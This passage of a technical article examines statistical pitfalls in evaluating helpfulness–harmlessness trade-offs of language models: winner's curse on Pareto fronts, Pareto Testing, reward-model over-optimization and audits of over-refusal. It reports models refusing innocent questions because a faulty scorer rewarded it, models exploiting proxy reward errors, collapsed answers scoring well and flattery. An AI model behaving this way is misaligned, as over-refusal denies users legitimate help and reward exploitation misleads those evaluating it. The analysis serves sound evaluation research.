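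A front produced by chance among identical policies also looks like a trade-off. If the errors are independent, the highest measured helpfulness is on average 1.59 standard errors too high, while the same policy's measured harmlessness is correct on average. The reverse holds for the policy with the highest measured harmlessness. Suppose every policy's true scores are 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.90 for harmlessness, and the developer tests each on 200 ordinary and 200 dangerous prompts. The standard errors are 0.032 and 0.021, so the best measured scores will average about 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.93 for harmlessness. The developer would see one policy that seems more helpful, another that seems safer and perhaps a balanced one in between, and might try to choose between them even though they are identical.

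### Why noise raises hypervolume

The area of a single policy's rectangle is right on average if its two errors are independent. With several policies, however, the outer edge of the dominated region comes from whichever ones were luckiest. The best measured helpfulness widens the region by about m_K standard errors over nearly its full height, and the best measured harmlessness raises it over nearly its full width. For K identical policies and a corner at (0, 0), hypervolume is too large by about

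m_K × (J₁ × SE₂ + J₂ × SE₁),

where J₁ and J₂ are the true scores and SE₁ and SE₂ their standard errors. The table applies this to the policies at (0.70, 0.90), whose true hypervolume is 0.630 however many of them a method submits.

| Identical policies submitted | Average points on the front | Overstatement of the best score (standard errors) | Average measured hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.630 |
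| 5 | 2.28 | 1.16 | 0.681 |
| 11 | 3.02 | 1.59 | 0.700 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 0.729 |

A method that submits eleven of these policies would beat one that submits five by about 3%, with no real difference between them. This bias adds to the genuine hypervolume that extra points contribute on a real front, and it would also inflate the hypervolume of fronts built from prompt clusters. The bias is smaller for policies that really differ, because each part of the front has fewer candidates.

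Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, show a similar effect in ordinary machine learning. They tried random settings for a credit-risk model and used a validation set to select the settings that were undominated on precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags). They then scored the selected settings on a separate test set, where some turned out to dominate others. This gives two hypervolumes on the test set, an optimistic one that assumes users pick the settings that are still undominated and a pessimistic one that assumes they pick those that turned out worse.

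| Settings tried | Validation hypervolume | Test, pessimistic | Test, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |

Validation hypervolume cannot fall as the search adds settings. Between 200 and 500 settings, it rose from 0.643 to 0.656, while the pessimistic test hypervolume fell from 0.606 to 0.572. For a second type of model, both the pessimistic and optimistic test hypervolumes fell over the same range. Feurer and colleagues call one model type better only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By that rule, the second type was better after 50 settings and the first after 200, while the comparison was inconclusive after 100 and 500. The results come from one split of one dataset, so the exact numbers mean little, but a researcher who looked only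 at validation hypervolume would have thought that every extension of the search improved the results.

### How many prompts it takes to tell A from B

In the A to E example, models A and B have harmful rates of 5% and 9%. If the developer tests each on its own 200 dangerous prompts, A should give about 10 harmful answers and B about 18. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

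√(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.09 × 0.91/200) = 0.025,

so the true gap of 0.04 is about 1.6 standard errors. The usual threshold for a statistically significant difference is 1.96. A test of this size would reach it only about 35% of the time, and in about 6% of tests B would look safer than A.

Statisticians often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of prompts per model is then

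n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²,

where p_A and p_B are the two harmful rates. For A and B this comes to roughly 630 prompts each. The gap appears squared in the denominator, so small gaps are expensive: separating 5% from 7% takes about 2,200 prompts each.

Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed. Prompts that are hard for every model raise both harmful rates, and this shared error cancels in the difference. Only the prompts on which exactly one model gives a harmful answer count toward the comparison. If A and B differ in this way on 8% of the prompts, about 385 shared prompts give the same 80% power. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the rewrites in a round were more like one another than like the instruction they would replace, so comparisons among the rewrites had less noise than comparisons with that instruction.

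### Why knees move

Knee rules depend on differences between neighboring scores, and a difference has a larger error than either score alone. On the true scores of the A to E example, the angle rule picks B, where the front turns 30 degrees, over C, where it turns 20. Suppose each model is tested on 200 dangerous prompts, and B's measured harmlessness is one standard error too low while C's is one standard error too high. Errors of that size are common. The turn at B falls to 15 degrees and the turn at C rises to 33, so the rule picks C, which has a true harmful rate of 25%.

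The winner's curse inflates the knee's scores on both objectives. If the axes are scaled so that the standard errors are equal, the line rule picks whichever of the eleven identical policies has the largest sum of its two errors. The standard deviation of that sum is √2 times that of a single error, so the largest of the eleven sums averages 1.59 × 1.41 = 2.24 standard errors, or 1.12 on each objective. The chosen policy would look to a developer like a sensible compromise that does well on both objectives, although it differs from the other ten only by luck.

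For this reason, some researchers do not trust software to find a knee. Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026), in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, trained neural networks to replace slow chemistry calculations in simulations of space. They obtained 16 fronts that traded accuracy against running time and chose a point near each knee by hand. They say that automatic methods can be sensitive to "sampling noise and small perturbations of the front", and that their fronts differed too much in shape and scale for a single rule.

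Measuring how stable the knee is tells the developer more than picking it by eye. A person can ignore an obvious fluke but still sees the same noisy points as the software, and a colleague might choose differently. To measure stability, the developer can draw new sets of prompts at random, with repeats, from the ones already tested, find the knee for each set and count how often each model is chosen. If B is chosen in 95% of the draws, the recommendation is fairly safe from sampling noise. If B is chosen in 50% and C in 40%, the developer needs more prompts or another way to choose.

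### A fresh test set

The standard remedy for the winner's curse is to choose a point using one set of prompts and report its scores from another. The errors on the second set did not affect the choice, so they average out to zero. The drawback is that each set is smaller. Splitting 200 prompts in half raises the standard error in each half by 41%.

For a whole front, the developer should fix the list of models after the first set and report every model's scores on the second. Some models will be dominated on the second set. Deleting them would mean selecting again, and Feurer and colleagues warn that this overstates the hypervolume a user can expect, because the user might have picked one of the deleted models. It also rewards a method for submitting as many models as possible and using the test scores to select among them.

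Repeated runs on the same prompts are only a partial substitute for new prompts. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes the hypervolume of the noisy scores from an "effective" hypervolume, calculated from each solution's average scores over 30 repetitions. For a language model, repetition averages out randomness in the wording of its answers, but only new prompts can reveal that the original set was unusually easy.

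Hu and Tang tested a small audit of this kind. After 19 rounds with a 16-question selection set, they scored the original and current instructions on 64 unused questions. The audit used about a tenth of the system's testing budget and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. They estimate that an audit would need a few hundred questions to detect gains of a few points.

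Correcting the estimate also doesn't improve the choice itself. Bastani and colleagues note that the newer statistical corrections, which don't require setting aside half the data, still only correct the estimate for a policy already chosen. Hu and Tang's results fit this. They tried a rule that picked a rewrite on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, the systems that used this rule ended 1.6 points below those that kept the best-scoring rewrite, a difference that could be due to chance.

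### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each measured score toward a value that the other scores suggest. In its simplest form,

adjusted score = group average + λ × (measured score − group average),

where λ is again the reliability. Suppose a developer trains several models the same way with different random seeds. Their measured harmlessness averages 0.90 with a variance of 0.0009, and sampling error accounts for 0.00045 of it. The reliability is then one half, and a model that scored 0.934 gets an adjusted score of 0.917. If sampling error explains all the variation, the reliability is zero, every model gets the group average, and the chance front collapses to the single point it should be.

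In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, the best rewrite's real advantage over the others in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. Shrinking the measured advantages brought their average to within 0.6 points of the real one, compared with 5.0 points without the adjustment. Shrinking the total gains of complete runs also removed most of the average overstatement. For individual pairs of task and model, though, the errors in the adjusted gains still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because all the candidates shared an error that comparing them could not reveal.

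Fitting a smooth curve to each objective's scores as the weight changes, and pulling each score toward its curve, is better than shrinking all the models' scores toward one average, because training for different preference vectors is supposed to make the models different. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) describes a related approach, in which a statistical model estimates every design's true scores and the front consists of the designs that are undominated on those estimates. The quality of such a front depends on how well the model fits, since an overly smooth curve would erase a real knee.

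### Intervals for the front

A developer can also report how far the whole true front might be from the measured one. Eleven models with two scores each need 22 confidence intervals. For all 22 to contain the true scores with at least 95% probability, the developer can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them, which widens each interval from 1.96 to about 3.05 standard errors on either side.

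The two intervals for a model form a box around its point. The lower left corners of the boxes define a pessimistic front and the upper right corners an optimistic one. If every interval is correct, the true front lies between these two, and the true hypervolume lies between their hypervolumes. One model certainly dominates another only if its lower left corner is better than the other's upper right corner on both objectives.

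The boxes are large when samples are small. With 200 prompts per objective and true scores of 0.70 on helpfulness and 0.90 on harmlessness, they extend about 0.10 and 0.065 to either side, respectively. Boxes this large would usually stop a developer from taking the chance front of eleven identical policies seriously, but they would also hide many real differences, including the one between A's and B's harmful rates.

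### Sampling where the doubt is

Testing every model on the same number of prompts wastes effort on models that are clearly dominated. Adaptive methods start with a few prompts per model, settle the easy cases, and use the remaining prompts on the close ones.

Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, designed such a method for LLM arenas, websites where users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The objectives are kinds of task, such as code and math. For each model and objective, the method estimates how often the model would beat a randomly chosen opponent. They prove that, under the usual statistical model of such votes, this win rate ranks the models in the same order as their underlying quality, so both measures give the same front.

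The method works in rounds, and the gap it can resolve halves each round. After each round, it rejects a model if another beats it on every objective by more than the remaining error, and accepts a model once there is enough evidence that no other model beats it on every objective. Once a model is accepted or rejected, it gets no further tests of its own, but other models can still be tested against it. With the error rate set at 5%, the method returns exactly the right front at least 95% of the time.

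The number of votes the method needs grows with the sum of 1/Δ² over the models, where Δ is the margin by which each model is on or off the front. A model that misses the front by 0.01 therefore needs about 100 times as many votes as one that misses it by 0.1. Shan and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this 1/Δ² growth in the worst case.

The method was tested on votes drawn at random from the records of three arenas. The largest had 35 models and five objectives, with three models on the front. The method and three alternatives that sampled uniformly all found the correct front in all 100 trials on each dataset. One alternative, the same method without early elimination, needed 4 to 17 times as many votes as the full method. The other two needed 1.2 to 301 times as many. In simulations where all the dominated models were equally hard to rule out, early elimination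 saved almost no votes.

The method removes a model from the front only if another is strictly better on every objective, so its front can include models that the usual definition excludes. The guarantee also requires every Δ to be above zero. With eleven identical policies, the method might never stop sampling, so a developer who suspects near-ties needs to decide how small a difference to ignore.

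*Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Saerens, Silue and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for developers who don't know in advance when the budget will run out. It divides its tests between the options that currently seem to be on the front and those that would form the front if the current one were removed. It can report its best guess at the front, and a measure of confidence in that guess, at any moment. The paper's test problems show that close calls can make a problem with few options harder than one with many. By the same sum of 1/Δ², a problem with five options had a difficulty of about 238,000, while one with 60 options had a difficulty of about 15,000.

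### Pareto Testing

Often a developer does not need the whole front and only wants the most helpful model that stays within a safety limit. Applying the limit directly to measured scores is risky. The most helpful model that seems to pass will often be close to the limit, and it may have passed by luck. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, proposed a procedure that limits this risk:

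1. Divide the prompts at random into two sets.
2. Score all the candidates on the first set and keep the undominated ones.
3. Still using the first set, order these from the strongest evidence of meeting the limit to the weakest.
4. Test them in that order on the second set, and stop at the first failure.
5. Among the models that passed, choose the most helpful.

Each test starts by assuming that the model's true harmful rate is above the limit. It computes a p-value, the highest probability of seeing so few harmful answers under that assumption. The model passes if the p-value is below a chosen error rate, such as 5%.

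Testing many models usually requires a stricter threshold for each, since every test is another chance to pass a bad model by luck. The fixed order makes this unnecessary. Testing stops at the first failure, so the procedure can certify a bad model only if the first model in the order that truly exceeds the limit passes. The probability that it passes is at most 5%, so the probability of certifying any bad model is also at most 5%. The argument depends on fixing the order before anyone looks at the second set.

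With the five models A to E, a limit of 10% on harmful answers and 500 dangerous prompts in the second set, the first set will normally rank A first and B second. If both then perform exactly at their true rates on the second set, A gives 25 harmful answers and B gives 45. If A's true rate were 10%, the chance of 25 or fewer would be below 0.0001, so A passes. If B's true rate were 10%, the chance of 45 or fewer would be about 0.25, so B fails, testing stops, and the developer can certify A but not B.

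B's true rate is 9%, so it meets the 10% limit, but 500 prompts are usually too few to show this. To pass, a model can give at most 38 harmful answers, which is a measured rate of 7.6%. B would pass about 15% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 5,400 prompts. If the developer instead divided the 5% chance of error equally among the five models, the maximum number of harmful answers would fall from 38 to 34.

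A gives useful answers to 20% of ordinary requests and B to 45%, so the developer gives up more than half of the helpfulness because the test could not show that B was within the limit, although it was. The developer can test B on more prompts, but must decide on the number before seeing the results. Another option is to train more models between A and B. One with a true harmful rate of 7% would pass on 500 prompts about 73% of the time. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023) automate this idea in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*. They use the sample size and the limit to work out which part of the front is likely to pass and still be useful, and search for new candidates only there.

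The original experiments were about efficiency rather than safety. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues reduced the computation a language model needed by skipping parts of it, and limited how much accuracy the model could lose. They had 6,480 settings to choose from and allowed a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. On a task of judging whether a passage answers a question, they repeated the selection on 100 random divisions of the data. When they simply chose the setting that needed the least computation among those that seemed to meet the limit, the true loss exceeded the limit in more than 10% of the divisions. With Pareto Testing, this happened in no more than 10%. Across all five tasks, Pareto Testing also selected settings that needed less computation than those selected by other methods with the same guarantee. Their p-values come from a formula that works for any score between 0 and 1.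 For yes-or-no judgments, this formula is stricter than the exact calculation used for A and B, but it would give the same verdict on both.

The guarantee holds only if the prompts in the second set are independent draws from the same mix of requests that the model will face in use. A test on ordinary harmful questions therefore gives no guarantee for users who search for wording that gets past the model's training. The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a model can pass at 5% overall and still fail half the time on a rare and serious kind of request. The developer can add a separate limit for that kind of request and require the model to meet both.

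The second set also works only once. If B fails and the developer keeps retraining it and testing it on the same 500 prompts until it passes, the prompts have become a selection set, and the final result is again subject to the winner's curse.

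## Reward model error: experiments with second scorers

Using more prompts reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't correct a reward model that makes the same mistake every time. If a harmlessness scorer scores refusals too highly, a model that refuses often will get too high a score whether it is tested on 200 prompts or 200,000. Testing on a second, held-out set of prompts doesn't help either if the same scorer is used for both sets.

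The damage grows when developers also train on that scorer. Its score for an answer is

s = r + b,

where r is the score the answer deserves and b is the scorer's error. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and an answer can score high because it is good or because b is large. A front drawn with the same scorer counts both as improvement.

### Why the ends of a front are most exposed

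In the idealized form of the usual training problem, training on two scorers multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

exp[(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)/β],

where w₁ and w₂ are the preference weights and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each scorer's errors count in proportion to its weight. At the harmless end of the front, the harmlessness scorer's errors have their full effect, and the helpfulness scorer has no weight with which to offset them.

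Suppose a user asks about the health benefits of yogurt, and the starting model refuses 2% of the time. The harmlessness scorer wrongly rates a refusal 2 points above an informative answer, while the helpfulness scorer rightly rates it 2 points below. The table shows how often the trained model refuses.

| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Refusals with β = 0.5 | Refusals with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
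| (0.5, 0.5) | 2% | 2% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 18% | 89% |
| (1, 0) | 53% | 99.8% |

With equal weights, the two scorers' effects cancel out. Toward the harmless end, each extra refusal raises measured harmlessness and lowers measured helpfulness, so the plot shows a trade-off even though an answer about yogurt is both helpful and harmless.

### Fronts scored a second time

Lee and colleagues found this problem in their own experiments. They rescored every method's existing answers with reward models that no method had used in training, and published the results as plots without numbers. On both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, MAESTRO still had the outermost front, while the Rewards-in-Context front fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this fall to Rewards-in-Context's training on target scores, which makes it depend more than the other methods on the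 reward models that produced those scores.

On HH-RLHF, the second scoring also exposed a fault in the harmlessness scorer that all the methods had trained on. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer rewarded these refusals, but the held-out scorer penalized them. As a result, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness in the second scoring.

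Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner test because they consider refusal the right response to its prompts. For the same reason, this fault can hardly show up in it. Some BeaverTails prompts, such as the one about hunting for fun, also don't call for a refusal.

MAESTRO's lead under two sets of scorers is better evidence than a lead under one. But two scorers can share a fault. When they disagree, the scores alone don't show which is right, though in the yogurt case anyone could tell by reading the answer.

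### How a harmlessness scorer comes to reward refusals

The harmlessness scorer in these experiments learned from the part of HH-RLHF in which people compared answers for harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, show that this kind of training reliably produces the yogurt fault. They trained 54 reward models from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models, a third on only the harmlessness comparisons, a third on only the helpfulness comparisons, and a third on both. Each test measured how often a reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

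| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe question, should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Unsafe question, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Easy comparisons of chat answers | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Good answer against one that only looks good | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

The first two rows come from XSTest, a set of questions designed to reveal exaggerated caution. When a question only sounded dangerous, the harmlessness-only models preferred the wrong response about 94% of the time. The last row covers the opposite end of the front, where the helpfulness-only models usually preferred an answer that looked helpful but did not do what the user asked. Putting all the weight on helpfulness therefore risks training a model to produce such answers.

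Part of the trade-off that alignment papers plot probably comes from the scorers rather than from the goals. On HH-RLHF, as on BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues' two scorers agreed on only 26% of pairs. Many HH-RLHF questions are innocent, so the two goals should rarely conflict on them, but the scorers apparently disagree on those questions too.

Training one reward model on both kinds of comparison reduced the bias toward refusing. But of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the combined models got only about 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. To find the cause, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons, the network's computing units, that were most active on each kind of data. About half were common to both goals, compared with 30% by chance. Switching off these shared neurons lowered the combined models' accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness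 tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

When the shared neurons' activity was copied from each specialist into the combined model, the two specialists usually pushed its accuracy on harmlessness tests in opposite directions. This suggests that the goals compete for the same neurons. The effect nearly vanished on helpfulness tests. All the models were small, and larger reward models may separate the goals better.

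### High scores for broken answers

Gu and colleagues checked their answers with a simple program instead of a second reward model. The program marked an answer as collapsed if any phrase of up to four consecutive words appeared more than three times, or if the answer had fewer than five words. For example, when a user announced a plan to extort money from a chief executive, one model repeated "What?" a dozen times. Such an answer contains nothing dangerous, so a harmlessness scorer is unlikely to give it a low score.

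The table gives the share of collapsed answers, averaged over each method's preference vectors.

| Method, in order of hypervolume | Collapsed answers |
|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 7.03% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 41.88% |
| MODPO | 13.99% |
| Separate run for each weighting | 35.39% |
| Rewarded Soups | 31.29% |
| MOD | 49.71% |

Rewards-in-Context had the second-highest hypervolume, yet about two in five of its answers were broken. The reward models may have given those answers high scores, or the intact answers may have offset them. Either way, the front did not show a fault that a reader would notice within minutes.

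The collapsed answers might also help explain why Rewards-in-Context did so badly when Lee and colleagues rescored it with held-out reward models, if those models penalize repetition more heavily. This is only a possibility, because the two teams trained their own versions and Rewarded Soups had a collapse rate of 31% without a similar fall in score.

In Gu and colleagues' comparisons, using a small, high-scoring training set reduced the collapse far more than avoiding the weighted sum used in linear scalarization. The untrained base model collapsed on 18.63% of answers, and ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset raised this to 35.74%, about the same as the method with a separate run for each weighting. Fine-tuning on only the hundred answers with the highest weighted sums lowered the rate to 6.74%, and using a hundred answers chosen by their own method lowered it to 6.11%. These results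 don't support their view that linear scalarization causes the collapse by teaching a model conflicting patterns. Nor do they show that optimizing for reward caused it, since ordinary fine-tuning produced just as much collapse.

### How over-optimization works

Over-optimization is training that keeps raising a reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Errors unrelated to quality are not enough to make quality fall. Suppose quality and error vary independently across answers, both normally distributed with the same spread, and the developer keeps the best-scoring of 16 answers. On average, the score rises by 2.5 standard deviations of true quality, and true quality rises by 1.25. Both keep rising with more candidates. For quality to fall, the highest-scoring answers must be worse than those just below them, which happens when the reward model's largest errors are among the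 highest-scoring answers.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that set the pattern for later work. Gao and colleagues treated one fixed reward model, the gold model, as the truth and used it to label training data for other reward models, called proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the result with the gold model. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the starting model, then declined. They measured distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

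Those experiments did not yield a clear rule for how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad and colleagues derived one for a simplified case in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M human comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this ceiling and only gives the language model more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors. The ceiling rises very slowly with data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

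Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the number of candidate answers at which picking the proxy's top-scored answer gave the highest gold score. That peak closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. Because the gold model was itself a reward model, the experiment measures how well small scorers imitate a large one and would miss any error they share with it.

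Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for what a faulty scorer costs. For a single prompt, the loss in true reward is

Cov(r, m_r − m_s),

where m_r and m_s are the factors by which ideal training on the true reward r or on the score s would multiply each answer's probability. The covariance is over the starting model's answers. If the scorer overrates every answer equally, the two factors are the same and the loss is zero. Only errors that differ between answers do damage.

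The drift penalty β controls how much damage scorer errors do. If a scorer overrates one answer by a point relative to the others, training makes that answer too likely relative to them, by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 148 when β is 0.2. The loss in true reward cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst true rewards.

Because the formula uses only the starting model's answers, Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest comparing reward models before any training. The developer samples answers, has a trusted scorer rate them, and estimates how training on each candidate reward model would change the trusted score. The method needs the trusted scorer only for these sampled answers. The estimate becomes less reliable when β is small, because a few high-scoring answers then dominate it.

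### An accurate scorer can still mislead

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that a reward model can predict human judgments well on ordinary answers and still be unsafe to optimize, even if the developer splits the data. Their example concerns a single decision t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from zero to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to zero at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited noise-free data, with every value of t equally common, but fits a straight line through the origin. This model is misspecified because no slope makes the line match the true outcome.

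If the peak is 10 at t₀ = 0.98, the fitted line is 9.9t. It explains 92% of the variation in outcomes, because it is badly wrong only in the last 2% of the range. An optimizer that maximizes the line's prediction picks t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 9.9 and the true outcome is zero.

Sample splitting doesn't help because a line fitted to a second sample also predicts 9.9. Splitting removes errors that come from chance, but this error comes from the kind of model the analyst chose. A developer who trains a second reward model of the same type on the other half of the comparisons takes the same risk. Bastani and colleagues also construct an example in which the model family contains the truth, but the usual safeguards against overfitting bias its estimates and cause the same problem.

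A simulation tested how large the effect could be in practice. It modeled a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, but was designed so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard evaluation still reported gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in published studies of real programs. This doesn't show that the real programs failed. After seeing the criticism, one of the original teams reevaluated its program with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes and still found gains.

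### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as models are added, the result of training on this average approaches the result of training on the expected score of such models, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the models' errors average out to zero, training therefore approaches what the true reward would have achieved, but averaging does not remove an error that the models share.

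If half the variance of each reward model's error is common to all the models, averaging five of them removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles, but they cite earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimization without eliminating it, a result their theorem explains.

An ensemble could still have an error like the yogurt fault. Tanwar and Atanasova's figure of 5.8% is an average over 18 harmlessness-only models, covering six architectures with three random seeds each. Averaging these models' scores would still favor refusing safe questions. A useful ensemble needs models trained on different data, including examples where answering is the right response.

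### Checking the scorer as the model improves

A developer might plan to test the reward model regularly on the language model's latest answers. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how such tests can go wrong because the language model has improved. They consider tasks in which an answer must meet two conditions, each with its own scorer. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it is both harmless and helpful, and the developer wants to test the harmlessness scorer. The test takes a random success and a random failure, and measures how often the scorer rates the success higher, with ties counting as half. This probability is called the AUC, and it equals

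(1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross,

where q is the share of failures that are harmless but unhelpful. A_own is the scorer's result against harmful failures, and A_cross is its result against harmless ones.

A perfect harmlessness scorer always ranks successes above harmful failures but can only tie them with harmless ones, so its AUC is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that are harmless. If 60% of the failures are harmful, its AUC is 0.80. After successful safety training, perhaps only 5% are harmful, and its AUC falls to 0.525, barely above chance.

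Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on school math problems, where one condition was to put the final answer in a box. Training raised the success rate per attempt from 30% to 65%. The format scorer's AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.506, although the scorer still recognized missing boxes with 99.5% accuracy.

The worse of two scorers can also do better on the test. Cieślak and Łubiński used comments that people had labeled for emotions, and defined a success as a comment with neither annoyance nor gratitude. A scorer trained to detect annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 on that task but only 0.442 on the combined test. Mixing in a gratitude score lowered its AUC for annoyance to 0.570 but raised its AUC on the combined test to 0.681. They chose this pair of emotions afterward because q was high, so the result shows that the reversal can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

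Retraining a scorer on the latest answers after a low result can make the problem worse, because those answers contain few examples of the failure the scorer must recognize. In the same collection, an annoyance scorer retrained with correct labels but only eight annoyed comments had an AUC of 0.545. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each scorer on the kind of failure it is meant to detect and keeping examples of that failure in the training data. For a safety team, that means saving harmful answers from older models even after newer models stop producing them.

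### Human checks

People can judge a random sample of each model's answers, and the developer can use their judgments to correct the reward model's average:

corrected average = scorer's average on all answers + average of (human score − scorer's score) on the sample.

This is a simple case of the estimator that Bastani and colleagues recommend over predictions alone. It is right on average however bad the scorer is, as long as the human scores are right and the sample is random. A bad scorer only makes the estimate less precise. In refugee matching, nobody can observe how a family would have done in another city, whereas a developer can generate a model's answers and show them to people.

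Suppose a scorer gives 2,000 answers an average harmlessness of 0.93. On a random 200 of them, human scores are 0.10 lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The corrected average is 0.83, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.87. The developer needs a separate sample for every model on the front, because a scorer's errors are usually largest at the ends. A correction measured on the balanced model would miss the scorer's errors on refusals at the harmless end.

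Human judgments also have faults. People may prefer an answer that flatters them, as OpenAI found when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Clear written instructions help, as does asking a narrow question, such as whether the model refused a request it should have answered.

### Rule-based scores

Rules avoid the errors of a trained scorer. A program that checks whether a math answer is in a box gives the same result every time, and anyone can inspect it. But a rule measures only what its designer wrote down. Gu and colleagues' program marks "I can't help you" as collapsed because it has only four words, and it misses an answer that makes the same point ten times in different words. Their description, read literally, would also cover any answer that uses "the" four times, but ParetoHqD's low rate of collapsed answers suggests that the program counts something narrower.

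The more a rule simplifies a goal, the more it changes what the front shows. Measuring helpfulness by word count, for example, would eliminate scorer noise, but the axis would then measure length. A model could score as more helpful by repeating itself, and a short, correct answer would look unhelpful.

Rules work better as limits alongside a reward model than as replacements for it. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, only ParetoHqD and MODPO would have met a requirement that the collapse rate be below 20%. Rewards-in-Context would have failed it despite having the second-highest hypervolume.

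## Released models and deployment decisions: observation

Experiments produce families of models, but the public sees only the ones that developers release. Outside testers can plot those models by measuring two kinds of error. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and harmful compliance is answering a request that the model should have declined. Lower is better for both, so the ideal point is usually close to zero on each axis.

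### An audit of open models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. They used prompts from four public collections and focused on OR-Bench, which contains both harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful ones. The widths of their confidence intervals imply about 80,000 harmless prompts on OR-Bench but only about 650 harmful ones. Llama-3.3-70B labeled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and a second language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then labeled the same answers.

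Across the models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was practically zero (−0.032). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is almost no help in predicting how it handles harmful requests. Airavata, an Indian model, did poorly on both measures, refusing 40.7% of the harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones.

That one model strongly affects the correlation. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench scores is about −0.4, so models that refuse more tend to comply with less. With so few models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

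The results table, which lists 22 models, also shows which of them no other model dominates. The answer depends on the prompts.

| Prompts | Undominated models | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| OR-Bench | Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.64% | 0.01% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.58% | 0.00% |
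| XSTest | Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The two undominated models on OR-Bench are Qwen-2.5-32B and Mistral-7B, and few people would hesitate to choose Qwen-2.5-32B. Mistral-7B's over-refusal rate is only 0.13 points lower, and its harmful compliance rate is almost 14 points higher. Results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. DeepSeek-R1-32B gave almost no harmful answers on ToxiGen but gave them to 15.69% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts.

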